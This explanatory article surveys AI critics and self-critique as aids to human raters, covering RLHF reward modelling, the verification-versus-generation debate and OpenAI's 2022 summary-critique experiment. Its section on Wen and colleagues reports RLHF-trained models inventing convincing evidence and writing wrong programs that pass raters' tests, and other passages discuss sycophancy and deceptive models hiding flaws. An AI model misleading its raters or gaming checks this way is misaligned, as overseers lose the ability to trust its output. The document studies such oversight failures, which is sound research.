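# Self-critique and AI critics as aids to human evaluation: is recognising errors easier than avoiding them?

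## Why human raters need help, and what a critic does

A critic is a language model that reads a question and an answer and writes a critique, which explains in ordinary language what is wrong with the answer. When the same model also wrote the answer, researchers call this self-critique. Work on critics is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to judge AI output on tasks too hard for unaided people to judge reliably. It began because companies train their language models partly on human judgements, and people overlook mistakes. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives the examples of bugs in a large codebase and factual errors in a long essay, where hardly anyone will catch them all. A critic can help only if it notices errors that a similar model, or perhaps the same one, failed to avoid. It must also explain them well enough that people judge the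 answer better after reading the critique.

### From human choices to a training signal

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A developer starts with a model that can already produce passable answers and pays people, here called raters, to compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Training runs through far too many answers for raters to judge each of them, so the developer uses the recorded choices to train a second model, the reward model, which imitates the raters. It gives every answer a score, r. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the scores predict the choices like this:

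P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are equal, raters are predicted to pick A 50% of the time. This rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and 88% if it scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The developer then trains the original model again to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an exact formula for the ideal result. Each answer's old probability is multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how hard the training pushes for high scores, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. If β is 1 and one answer scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 2.7.

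The developer can also use the scores without retraining the model. In best-of-N, the developer draws N answers, scores them all and keeps the top one. A larger N has much the same effect as a larger β.

### Why a missed flaw earns a reward

The reward model is trained to match raters' choices, and nothing in the procedure checks whether an answer is correct. This matters less than one might fear if raters are merely careless. Suppose they compare a sound answer with a polished one that contains a false claim, and pick the wrong one 30% of the time. The reward model will then still score the sound answer higher, by about 0.85 points, though the gap should be larger.

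Now suppose the false claim reads so well that the flawed answer wins 60% of the comparisons. The reward model scores it about 0.4 points higher, which correctly predicts the raters' choices. Selecting or training on that score then makes the flaw more common. For example, if one answer in five has the flaw and, in the extreme case, flawed answers always outscore the rest, choosing the highest-scoring of eight answers (best-of-N sampling) raises the chance of a flawed answer from 20% to 83%.

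Shapira and colleagues prove the general version. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but their theorem covers any trait one can define. Under light training, a trait spreads if answers that have it score higher on average than answers that lack it. Under heavy training, the average can be a poor guide to whether a flaw spreads, because a few flawed answers with extreme scores may be enough to spread it. The theorem also shows that optimisation amplifies a bias already in the reward but does not create one, and that there is very little to amplify if the original model almost never produces the flaw.

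*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists a preference for longer answers and for fluent but wrong ones among the common errors in human preference data. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the roughly 320,000 human comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public dataset, are noisy. This can only be an estimate because many of the questions have no agreed right answer.

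In a psychology experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people chose the better of two chatbot answers and then explained their choice. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it. Participants did not report the swap in 91% of 200 such trials. One participant had picked an answer that traced the name "morning star" to the planet Venus, but then praised the other answer, which calls Lucifer himself a planet, as specific and accurate. This is weaker evidence about missed flaws than it looks, because the page no longer showed the two answers side by side. The swap therefore tests people's memory of their own choice at least as much as their attention to errors. Still, the result suggests that raters can find reasons for whatever text is in front of them.

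In the other half of the study, which bears more directly on training, Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping some of the labels. Swapping the 30% of pairs where the two answers were closest left the reward model with almost no signal, while swapping the 30% with the clearest winners left the signal mostly intact, so mistakes on the hard cases do the most damage. When Wu swapped half of all labels at random, which leaves no information in the data, best-of-N did no better than picking an answer at random, as judged by a reward model that Wu had trained on the original labels. Yet the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as N grew to 64, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

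### An experiment on misled raters, and a dispute about it

Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for the effect in people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used two base tasks, meaning the tasks whose answers are judged. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a given problem. Both tasks have known right answers, so the team could measure separately whether an answer was correct, whether a rater thought it was, and how the training reward scored it.

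The researchers trained small models with 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot had written only about 2.4 simple tests per program. 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

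| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading; human judgements of this same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading; general votes on chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming; the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. After training, wrong programs often passed every test the raters wrote. They were also harder to read, so the raters relied more on those tests. On the reading task, the trained model's invented evidence was more convincing than before. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, wrong answers misled raters far less often.

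This looked like the cleanest demonstration available until Chandna, Fluri and Carroll went through the code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they argued that bugs in the set-up may account for much of the effect. The training had cut each story down to its first few hundred tokens, which by their estimate left too little to settle the answer in 86–88% of cases. The reward model received no story at all, so a model trained this way could only guess and then argue well for its guess.

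Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model that could fit it, and had that model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they truncated the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result may therefore also have depended on the older model or its prompt. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Wen's team defended truncating the stories as a deliberate way to simulate raters who have no time to check a long document.

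That defence is reasonable for a model of bad supervision, but it means that the right-hand column tells us little about how far ordinary RLHF misleads people. The column before it is stronger evidence that raters need help, whatever the later training does. Before any reward training, paid readers with the passage in front of them approved more than four in ten of the wrong answers, and programmers who could run the code approved three in ten. Three minutes is short for a passage of that length, but Wen and colleagues point out that crowdsourced raters often spend about one.

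### What the critic supplies

While the rater is still deciding, a critic reads the question, the answer and any text the answer is about, and writes a critique. A useful critique can be modest, as in an example from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an early experiment on summaries. A short story describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and ends with the words "Minecraft Steve". Asked for the setting, the model answered that the story takes place in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game.

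A rater who had skimmed the story could confirm this in seconds by looking at the last line. A discriminator, which only reports whether an answer is good or flawed, would have given the rater nothing to look up. The rater checks each claim in the critique against the source, discards those that fail and then grades the answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic for bugs in code that makes the checking easier by attaching each comment to a quoted piece of the answer. All such designs assume that confirming a flaw someone has pointed out takes less work and skill than finding it.

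Critics make mistakes too, which researchers measure with recall and precision. Recall is the share of real flaws that the critique reports, and precision is the share of reported flaws that are real. Suppose an answer has 4 real flaws and a critique makes 6 claims, 3 of which correctly identify different flaws. Recall is 3 out of 4, or 75%, and precision is 3 out of 6, or 50%. The other 3 claims are hallucinated flaws, meaning problems that the critique reports but that do not exist. A critic can raise its recall by listing more complaints, but this usually lowers precision, so neither figure means much alone. When a critic misses a flaw, the rater has to find it alone, while a hallucinated flaw takes time to refute and may lead the rater to abandon a correct verdict.

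Measuring recall requires knowing how many flaws an answer contains, and for an ordinary answer nobody knows. Experimenters therefore often have someone plant an error in an answer and record it, then check whether the critic, or a rater with the critic's help, finds it. But errors people invent may not resemble the ones models make.

### Correcting the answer and judging the answer

The same critique can go to the model that wrote the answer or to a human rater. In the Minecraft example, Saunders and colleagues also gave the critique back to the model, which produced a new summary set "in the video game Minecraft". This is self-correction, which needs no human reader and succeeds if the second answer is better than the first. In assisted evaluation, the answer stays the same and the critique succeeds if it makes the rater's verdict more accurate. McAleese and colleagues make the same distinction,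 saying that this kind of oversight is meant to improve the human judge's ability rather than the base model's. Better verdicts may eventually improve the model, but only through the reward model and another round of training.

Critiques can help a human rater judge an answer or help a model revise it, and people often cite success at one as evidence for the other. That inference is shaky in both directions. A critique can persuade a rater to reject a program that the model cannot repair, and a model can improve its answer using a critique too cryptic for any rater to use. Hallucinated flaws also have different effects, since a model that revises without supervision may spoil a correct answer where a rater would have checked the claim and dropped it. If a developer has the model critique and repair its answers before any rater reads them, the remaining flaws will tend to be the ones its critiques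 missed, so the same critic may give the rater little further help.

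## The argument that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them

Saunders and colleagues argue that a model can help by critiquing its own answers because recognising errors is easier than avoiding them. This is their reply to an objection they raise themselves, that a model that understood its mistakes could perhaps have avoided them.

The idea is older than their experiment. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) based a research programme on the assumption that evaluating an outcome is, for many tasks, easier than producing the correct behaviour. If so, people can train AI systems to do things people could not do themselves, starting with simple tasks and working up to harder ones. Leike and colleagues warn that success is not guaranteed. Leike later co-wrote the critique paper with Saunders and has defended the assumption at length.

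### Three comparisons under one slogan

The slogan covers at least three claims, and one can be true where another is false.

One claim is that judging an answer is easier than producing it. Saunders and colleagues give the example that most people can recognise a poor plot in a story, though few can write a good one. The judge in this case must consider the whole answer without help.

Saunders and colleagues also expect explaining a flaw to be harder than sensing that there is one. People tell cats from dogs at a glance, but they would struggle to say why a particular photo of a cat does not show a dog. A discriminator can rely on hunches of this sort, whereas a critic has to put them into words.

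The last claim is that checking a flaw someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike imagines a model that writes an entire codebase full of subtle bugs. If another model points out possible bugs, he says, he can decide whether each one is real much more easily than he could have found it. He offers this as a case of evaluation being easier than generation, but both tasks, finding bugs and checking reported ones, are ways of evaluating code that already exists.

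Whether critiques help raters depends mainly on how easily raters can check them. Even if judging a program takes as long as writing one, a rater with a list of suspected bugs and their line numbers will do better than a rater without it, provided that confirming a bug is quick. But if the critiques are so technical that raters cannot tell the true ones from the false, the critic is no use to them, even when judging is easier than writing.

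The other two comparisons matter for the critic, which has to find and describe the flaw. A developer can make up for some of the critic's weakness with a larger model, special training or more attempts. Making the raters better at checking is much harder.

Saunders and colleagues give an extreme case, in a discussion they label highly speculative. If code contained a common security hole that nobody had discovered, raters would approve it, so a discriminator trained on their verdicts would learn to approve such code too. A critic might still describe the hole, because raters could recognise it once they had read the description.

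### A worked example with nine variables

We can count the work involved in one of the same paper's artificial tasks. The model receives a logical formula and has to set each variable to true or false so that the whole formula is true. The formula is a list of clauses, each made of three conditions joined by "or", and it is true only if every clause is true. Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT, for satisfiability with three conditions per clause.

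The paper's example has nine variables, a to i, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible assignments. The model proposed one in which b, d, g and i are true and the rest are false. The critique named a single clause:

(not g) or f or a

This clause holds if g is false, f is true or a is true. In the proposed assignment, g is true and both f and a are false, so the clause fails and the answer is wrong. To confirm the error, the reader needs only three of the nine values and none of the other clauses.

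Suppose the formula has 30 clauses, each with randomly chosen variables and negations. Each clause rules out one assignment in eight, so on average about 512 × (7/8)³⁰ ≈ 9 assignments satisfy them all. Someone trying assignments at random would typically need dozens of attempts to find one. Someone judging a proposed assignment would have to read up to 30 clauses without help, but only one with a correct critique.

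These differences grow quickly with the size of the problem. A hundred variables allow about 1.3 × 10³⁰ assignments, but the clause in the critique still has three conditions. Good solvers are far faster than trying every assignment, though no known method avoids exponential growth in running time on the hardest formulas.

In 3-SAT, judging an answer is easier than producing one, and checking a reported error is easier than finding it. For addition, often only the second is true. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025) lists adding two 900-digit numbers among the tasks where verifying often takes as much work as solving, since the checker has to redo the sum. A critique can still save most of that work. In a smaller example from Saunders and colleagues, the answer given for 505,579 + 900,050 is 1,505,629, and according to the critique, the hundred-thousands digit should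 be 4. The reader can confirm this by adding 5 and 9 to get 14 and seeing that the column to the right (0 + 0) cannot carry anything over.

### What the comparison with P and NP establishes

Saunders and colleagues support the slogan by citing P ⊆ NP, the result from complexity theory that every question in P is also in NP. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check within the same kind of limit. For example, NP includes the question of whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of true and false values for its variables, because such a choice is itself the proof.

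Every problem in P is also in NP (P ⊆ NP), because a checker who can solve a problem quickly can ignore the proof and solve the problem directly. This shows only that checking a proof need not be harder than solving the problem, and the two could still be equally hard.

The useful claim is that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems have answers a computer can check quickly but cannot always find quickly. Most computer scientists believe this, as Leike notes in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), but nobody has proved it.

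Even a proof that P differs from NP would leave a large gap between the theory and a rater's work. The theory concerns worst cases. The proof would mean that every method for 3-SAT is slow on some formulas, but a method might still be fast on nearly all the formulas that anyone cares about. The theory also describes how work grows as problems get larger without limit, while a rater has one essay or program of a fixed size.

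The analogy is more helpful for seeing how a rater and a critic divide the work. Saunders and colleagues treat the human as a computer that can only do quick computations and the model as one with unlimited power. If the model learns by copying human answers, it can learn only what people can already solve, which corresponds to P. If people just judge its answers, it can learn to solve problems whose solutions they can verify, which corresponds to NP. Adding a critic takes the pair into a larger class, whose standard problem asks whether there is an answer to which no convincing objection exists. Write V(a, c) = 1 if the rater, having checked critique c of answer a, accepts that it exposes a flaw. The question is then whether

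there is an answer a such that, for every critique c, V(a, c) = 0.

The rater only has to work out V for the critique at hand, while the critic searches through all possible critiques. (Critiques of critiques would add a further level.) The theory assumes that the critic has unlimited power, so it finds a critique that would convince the rater whenever one exists. A real critic may miss it, and when the critic finds nothing, the rater cannot tell whether there was anything to find.

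### Wentworth's counterexample

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth objects that the intuition comes from a biased selection of problems. By definition, NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to verify. The lesson from complexity theory is therefore that verification is easier than generation among problems where verification is easy, which he calls a rather less impressive claim.

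His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. Generating such a program is trivial, since a single line that prints a word will do. Verification requires determining whether a given program halts, and no algorithm can do this for every program.

Several readers replied that this compares one easy instance with all possible instances. A person who asks for a program that halts can reject any program that does not obviously halt, or require a proof that it does. Another example from the discussion shows how much a proof can help. Multiplying two primes is easy, but confirming from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors can be very hard. Someone who tries to factor 8,633 by testing the primes in order will fail 23 times before reaching 89, but someone who is told that 8,633 = 89 × 97 only has to do one multiplication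 and recognise two small numbers as prime. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* argues similarly that where its assumption fails, it holds again once the user also wants an explanation, because evaluating an explanation is typically easier than producing one.

Insisting on explanations can mean rejecting good work, a drawback Leike accepts in his 2022 post. He imagines a model writing code that depends on some number being prime. The model has a reliable "intuition" that the number is prime but can give no evidence for it. An assistant points out that the evidence is missing, and the developer throws the code away. This protects the developer from a hidden bug if the model is deceptive, but if the intuition was right, the developer has lost a good program and may have to settle for a much less efficient one. Leike thought that automated alignment research could tolerate even large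 losses of this kind because it does not compete in a market.

The discussion under Wentworth's post turned to adversaries, meaning authors who are trying to fool the checker. A defender of the slogan had pointed out that reviewing papers is easier than writing them. The reply was that this is only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. Someone who wants to hide a security hole can concentrate on one spot, while the reviewer has to check the whole program.

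The defender granted this, but argued that delegating work to AI depends on whether people can verify a flaw once it is pointed out. It is usually easy to verify a correct claim that code has a security problem, even if it is extremely hard to tell whether the code has one. The defender asked for examples of software with a vulnerability that remains hard to confirm after someone points it out. The best source seemed to be the Underhanded C contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. In the entries the defender had looked at, laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly when given a pointer to it.

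The opposing side answered that a lack of known counterexamples proves little, because people would have trouble recognising one even if they were shown it. It also pointed to juries, which hear each lawyer attack the other's case and still reach unreliable verdicts. Another reader doubted the comparison, because juries may misunderstand or ignore the legal criteria rather than misjudge the arguments. The defender had a stronger answer for software, where someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can demonstrate it by carrying out the attack.

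If people can run the code safely, a working attack will convince even a rater who could not follow the reasoning behind it. Flaws in an essay or a piece of policy advice cannot be demonstrated this way. The argument also covers only correct reports of flaws, and rejecting a hallucinated flaw may take much longer than confirming a real one. A rater can check a claim that a program fails on a particular input by running it, but may have to understand most of the program to dismiss a claim that it "may fail under heavy load". A critic that gives failing inputs or exact quotations is therefore much more useful than one that voices general concerns, even if both are right equally often.

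### Showing one flaw and showing that there are none

Checking is also asymmetric, because a single example can prove that an answer is flawed, but proving it flawless means ruling out every possible flaw. If a function takes a 64-bit number as input, one wrong result proves that it has a bug, but testing every input would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ runs, or roughly 580 years at a billion runs per second. A mathematical proof can sometimes replace the tests, but somebody has to produce the proof and state correctly what the function is supposed to do.

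One reader of Wentworth's post asked whether critics can get around this. An AI system points out a problem, people fix it, the system points out another, and so on. But people don't gain good reason at any stage to believe that the code now does exactly what they want. That would make the process inadequate for some purposes, such as when a single hidden flaw could cause a disaster.

In ordinary evaluation, a critic can be useful even if it misses some flaws. Suppose that 20% of answers contain a serious flaw, and that a critic finds a convincing critique for 60% of those and raises no false alarms. If a rater approves an answer when the critic has found nothing, the chance that the answer is flawed is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.80), or about 9%, down from 20%. The calculation assumes that the critic will miss the same share of flaws in the next batch of answers, which is unlikely once the model has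 learned in training to avoid the flaws the critic can find.

### Which tasks have the property

Leike argues in the 2022 post that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains. Spectators can tell who is ahead in a chess match they could never have played. Shoppers can compare phones they could not build, and companies can assess employees in a fraction of the time the work takes.

Leike's figures come from peer review. He estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. In an experiment at the conference, reviewing committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Much of this agreement could be chance, because two committees that reject most papers will often agree. If each accepted one paper in four at random, they would agree 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of the time.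 Committees can also agree and both be wrong. Still, the NeurIPS committees did better than this chance rate with about an eightieth of the effort of writing a paper. Leike claims only that the principle holds for getting a paper into NeurIPS.

Leike also gives exceptions. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot tell whether a pill contains what the label promises without laboratory equipment, and such markets are often full of low-quality products. Writing one's own signature is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine. Leike also thinks that when people dare not run code because it might contain an attack, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

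Wei also gives cases where verifying takes far longer than proposing. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits the general population. A critique makes the fact-checking manageable but does little to help test the diet. In the table below, the middle column follows Wei, and the right-hand column considers how checking applies to his examples.

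| Task | Judging the whole answer, compared with producing it | Checking one flaw that a critique points out |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Much easier | Look at one row, column or box |
| Adding two 900-digit numbers | About the same work | Redo one column and any carry |
| An essay full of factual claims | Can be harder | Look up one source |
| A new diet | Much harder | May take a trial lasting years |

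Wei also points out that people can make verification easier by doing some work in advance. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition maths problem, and with good tests anyone can check a program without reading it. A critique is similar preparation, but the critic has to write a new one for each answer and may get it wrong.

Wei is mainly interested in what this means for training, and proposes a "verifier's law" that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The most verifiable tasks have an objective truth, and their answers can be checked quickly, many at once and with little noise, and ranked by quality. If Wei is right, developers can train models on such tasks with automatic checks and have little need for raters. Raters and the AI critics that help them will then tend to be left with the tasks that are hardest to verify.

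Saunders and colleagues concede that some tasks may have no easier assistance task. Judging a plan to solve climate change may require answering complex economic questions, which may in turn require predicting the effects of climate change. A critic might object that the plan underestimates the cost of a carbon tax. The rater would then have to judge an economic forecast, which may be no easier than judging the plan.

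In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike reports that his team at Anthropic had not made much progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", although its scalable oversight research focused on them for a good part of 2025. He does not know why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has labels do not benefit from reasoning, so its techniques do not help with them. If so, the choice of test tasks may explain the poor results, and the techniques might work better on fuzzy tasks that do reward careful reasoning. But Leike counts automated alignment research among the hard fuzzy tasks, and in 2022 he was optimistic partly because he hoped such research would be easier to evaluate than to produce. He remains optimistic overall, in part because researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas of the field.

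### Why a model might see its own mistake

None of this explains how a model can find an error it has just made. At least three explanations are plausible, but they are inferred from how language models work, and experiments are needed to show how much each one matters.

The simplest reason a model can recognise errors it failed to avoid is sampling noise. A language model writes one token at a time and usually draws each at random according to the probabilities it has computed. Suppose an answer involves 50 separate choices and the model gives the right option a probability of 98% each time. All 50 choices will be right in only 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% of answers, even though the right option is the most likely at every step. A second look can catch these slips because the model still rates the wrong option as unlikely. If it rates the wrong option as more likely, however, most of its drafts will contain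 the mistake and it will probably miss the mistake on review.

Errors may also be harder to avoid than to recognise because a model can commit to an answer too early. A model that opens with "Yes" cannot delete the word, and everything it writes next depends on it. Even if the reasons favour "no", the most likely continuation may be a defence of "yes". A critic reads the whole answer before committing to a verdict. This difference should matter less for models that work through a problem at length before they answer, since they can revise their conclusion first.

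The critic also has a narrower task. Writing a summary means choosing, ordering and phrasing everything at once, whereas a critic can spend its whole response on whether one date matches the source. It can also try several times. If each critique has a 20% chance of naming the real flaw and the attempts are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one of eight critiques will name it. The rater can read all eight and discard the bad ones, which is practical only if checking a critique is quick. Attempts by the same model tend to resemble one another, so the real gain will be smaller.

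These explanations all concern errors that the model could have avoided on another try or with a closer look. They don't apply to a falsehood that it learned in training and repeats every time. A reader of Leike's 2026 post has a related worry that research automated by closely related models would lose a protection of human science, which corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. Self-critique is the extreme case, because the writer and the critic are the same model. Saunders and colleagues trained each of their models on both answering and critiquing so that the critic would have any information the writer had about its mistakes. For the same reason, the critic also shares every misconception the writer has. A critic from another developer might not, though models trained on much the same text will share many of them.

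## OpenAI's 2022 experiment: raters helped by critiques of summaries

A critic that shares the writer's misconceptions may still help a rater who can check each claim against the source text. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI published the first substantial test of this in June 2022. They trained a language model to summarise texts and criticise its own summaries, then measured whether paid raters found more flaws when they could read the critiques.

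### Training one model to write, criticise and revise

The base task was to answer a question by summarising one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting or the duties of a government office. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web articles, mostly news. Raters wrote the questions and usually included one on a topic the text did not cover, for which the right response was to give no answer.

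The team collected the training data in three rounds, because people could not criticise a model's summaries until a model had written some. After each round, the team trained a model on all the data collected so far. In the first round, raters wrote summaries for the model to imitate. In the second, they scored that model's summaries from 1 to 7, wrote critiques and revised the summaries to address each critique. In the third, the newly trained model wrote 8 to 16 critiques of each summary, and raters marked which ones were helpful. The final training set for this task held about 6,200 summaries, 15,300 critiques and 14,300 revisions, plus 31,300 judgements of whether a summary had a flaw and 41,700 of whether a critique was helpful.

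All of this training was by imitation. The model learned to predict what raters had written or decided, and it was not rewarded for convincing a reader.

The yes-or-no verdicts also gave the team a way to rank critiques. Given a critique and asked whether it is helpful, the model assigns a probability to "yes" and another to "no". Its helpfulness score is

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 0.75. The same calculation for the question of whether a summary contains a flaw gives a score for the summary. Raters needed some such warning, because the critic always produced a critique, even when the summary was perfect.

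### The test with raters

The team tested raters on texts of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, longer than those used in training, because they expected help to matter more on longer texts. Each question came with three summaries. The best model wrote one, and a rater wrote the other two, an honest one and a misleading one with a flaw that was meant to be serious but slow to find. Six other raters who hadn't seen the text before then judged one summary each, so that every summary had one rater with critiques and one without.

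The raters had to list as many flaws as they could think of, grade each flaw from minor to critical, and score the summary out of 7. They had no time limit, though they were instructed to read only as much of the text as they needed. Raters who had help saw up to eight critiques, sorted by helpfulness score, with the scores visible. They could click a button to copy a critique into their own list and then edit the wording, but they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied.

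One misleading summary described the duties of two government bodies in Azerbaijan. Its author had replaced the police with judges in a statement about preventing offences by the police service and ministry staff. The rater without help complained that the summary left out some duties, but did not mention the false claim about judges. The rater with help used a critique that pointed out the false claim, and graded the flaw as major. Both raters still scored the summary 5 out of 7.

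| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model summaries in which the rater found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average score of model summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Share of raters' critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |

Each ± is one standard error. If the two groups are independent, the 18-point difference in planted flaws found is about 2.5 times its own standard error, which would rarely happen by chance. Saunders and colleagues say that raters with critiques found the planted flaws 50% more often, but a rise from 27% to 45% is an increase of two thirds. The 50% figure fits another of their headline results, the increase in the total number of flaws that raters reported. Even with critiques, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws.

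Raters needed little extra time to find the additional flaws. In an earlier trial, raters without help spent 6.3 minutes on each summary and reported 0.74 flaws. Raters given eight critiques took the same time and reported 1.31, a rate of nearly 13 flaws an hour compared with about 7. Those given four critiques reported 1.06 and may have been slightly faster than raters without help.

Most of the flaws that aided raters listed came from the critic. Aided raters copied roughly as many critiques as unaided raters found altogether, which implies that they wrote only about half as many of their own as unaided raters did. Some of this drop is harmless, since raters don't need to rediscover a flaw they have already been shown. But the net gain is smaller than the number of flaws the critic contributed, because some of its critiques replaced ones that raters would have written themselves.

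### Whether raters accepted false critiques

A rater who believed every complaint, true or false, would also report more flaws and give lower scores, so these results alone do not show better judgement. To test for this, the team asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to check whether other raters had found the planted flaw and to judge all the other critiques those raters submitted.

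The share of critiques that were valid fell only slightly, from 73% without help to 71% with it. If help had simply made raters more gullible, that share should have dropped more. But raters submitted more critiques with help, so the number of invalid ones also rose. The table implies about 0.23 invalid critiques per misleading summary without help and about 0.39 with it, or roughly one extra invalid critique for every two extra valid ones.

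The check was also limited because every misleading summary contained at least one real flaw, which gave the critic something true to find. The critic wrote a critique even when a summary was flawless, and any such critique had to be false or a quibble. Nobody checked the critiques of the model's own summaries in the same way, so some of the rise from 54% to 78% could come from complaints about summaries that had little wrong with them.

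Raters evidently did not just follow the helpfulness scores. In ten published sets of summaries, aided raters used 38 of the model's critiques, 10 of which had scores below 0.25. One, with a score of 0.04, objected that a summary of the duties of the Isle of Man Treasury included details about its customs division. The rater who used it did not report the planted flaw, which was that the summary omitted how many other duties the Treasury has. It is harder to tell from these samples whether raters were using their own judgement or accepting too much, because the team drew them only from cases where every aided rater had used at least one critique.

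When two raters ranked critiques of the same summary by helpfulness, they agreed about 75% of the time, no better than when they ranked the summaries themselves. This gives some reason to doubt that critiques are much easier to judge than answers, since one might expect people to agree more often about something easier to judge. The comparison is imperfect, because two people can agree that two critiques are both true and still disagree about which is more useful. A rater can confirm that a ministry does not police judges just by finding the right sentence, but deciding whether an omission matters is closer to a question of taste.

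### Small flaws on an easy task

Raters who saw critiques reported more flaws at every level of severity, but the largest increase was in minor ones. Among the types of flaw, reports of omissions increased most, while reports of false statements rose modestly. Every summary leaves something out, so a critic can nearly always point to an omission and will usually be right.

For example, one rater without help gave full marks to a single sentence describing asynchronous programming as one of Python's methods for running several tasks at once. The rater with help adopted a critique that the answer should explain how waiting tasks free the processor for others, and scored it 5. The second score is not obviously more accurate. In another sample, a critique exposed a plain mistake in an honest summary, which said that the narrator's missing colleague was not at "the court" when the two men in fact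 worked at a golf course. The unaided rater had given that summary full marks.

A set of eight critiques also tended to contain fewer than eight distinct ideas. In a sample about a woman's family, six of the eight were about her children, and most of those were requests for the children's names. In another, all five critiques left after duplicates were removed were about the spelling of "principals".

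Effort may also explain part of the result. An unaided rater who notices a trivial omission has to decide whether it is worth typing out, while an aided rater can click a button. Aided raters would therefore report more minor flaws even if both groups noticed the same ones. Effort is a weaker explanation for the result on planted flaws, because the people who wrote those flaws intended them to be severe and raters had good reason to report them.

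The critic had learned from the same pool of raters it was now helping, so it could hardly have taught them new standards. Saunders and colleagues describe the effect as using models to make raters more careful. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike considers two similar explanations, that the raters may not have been that careful or that models that aren't very smart may still be good at noticing random flaws. He still called the result surprisingly strong, because the model was no better than people at a task that people do not find hard. The result made him more optimistic about using AI to assist human evaluation.

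If the critiques helped mainly by making up for inattention, the benefit may not carry over to tasks that are too hard even for careful raters. OpenAI listed the easiness of the task as an important limitation, noting that people need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. A rater who overlooked the judges in the Azerbaijan summary could settle the matter by rereading one passage, but learning which line of a proof is wrong is much less useful to someone who cannot follow the proof. An easy task also leaves less room for help to make a difference, though, so the effect could instead be larger on a harder one. The experiment does not show which is the case.

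### The comparison test that the team abandoned

Raters in the main experiment listed flaws, whereas in ordinary RLHF they choose the better of two answers. The team had first tried to study such comparisons. They treated the combined judgement of five unaided raters as correct and tested whether critiques brought a single rater's judgement closer to it.

Critiques written by people improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Critiques written by the model produced small improvements that could have been noise, although comparisons became faster. The design needed far more labelling to show any effect, and the team dropped it in favour of flaw-finding, where they expected an effect to be easiest to measure.

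This limits the experiment's usefulness to a developer who wants better training data. The experiment supports the claim that raters notice more when they have critiques, but it did not show that the model's critiques helped them choose the better answer more often. Human-written critiques did help, which suggests that the format can work and that the quality of the critic was the obstacle.

A former colleague of the team raised the same issue in a forum discussion of the paper. He thought the clearest test would have measured the speed and accuracy of aided raters against the judgement of people who had read the text carefully. But he noted that the effects were small and that a clear answer would have taken a huge amount of human time. He considered the planted flaws the cleanest evidence in the paper, though he was not fully satisfied with the control for time spent. Overall, he thought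 the paper was probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI output in a realistic setting, and a promising sign, but not yet a convincing demonstration that the approach works in practice.

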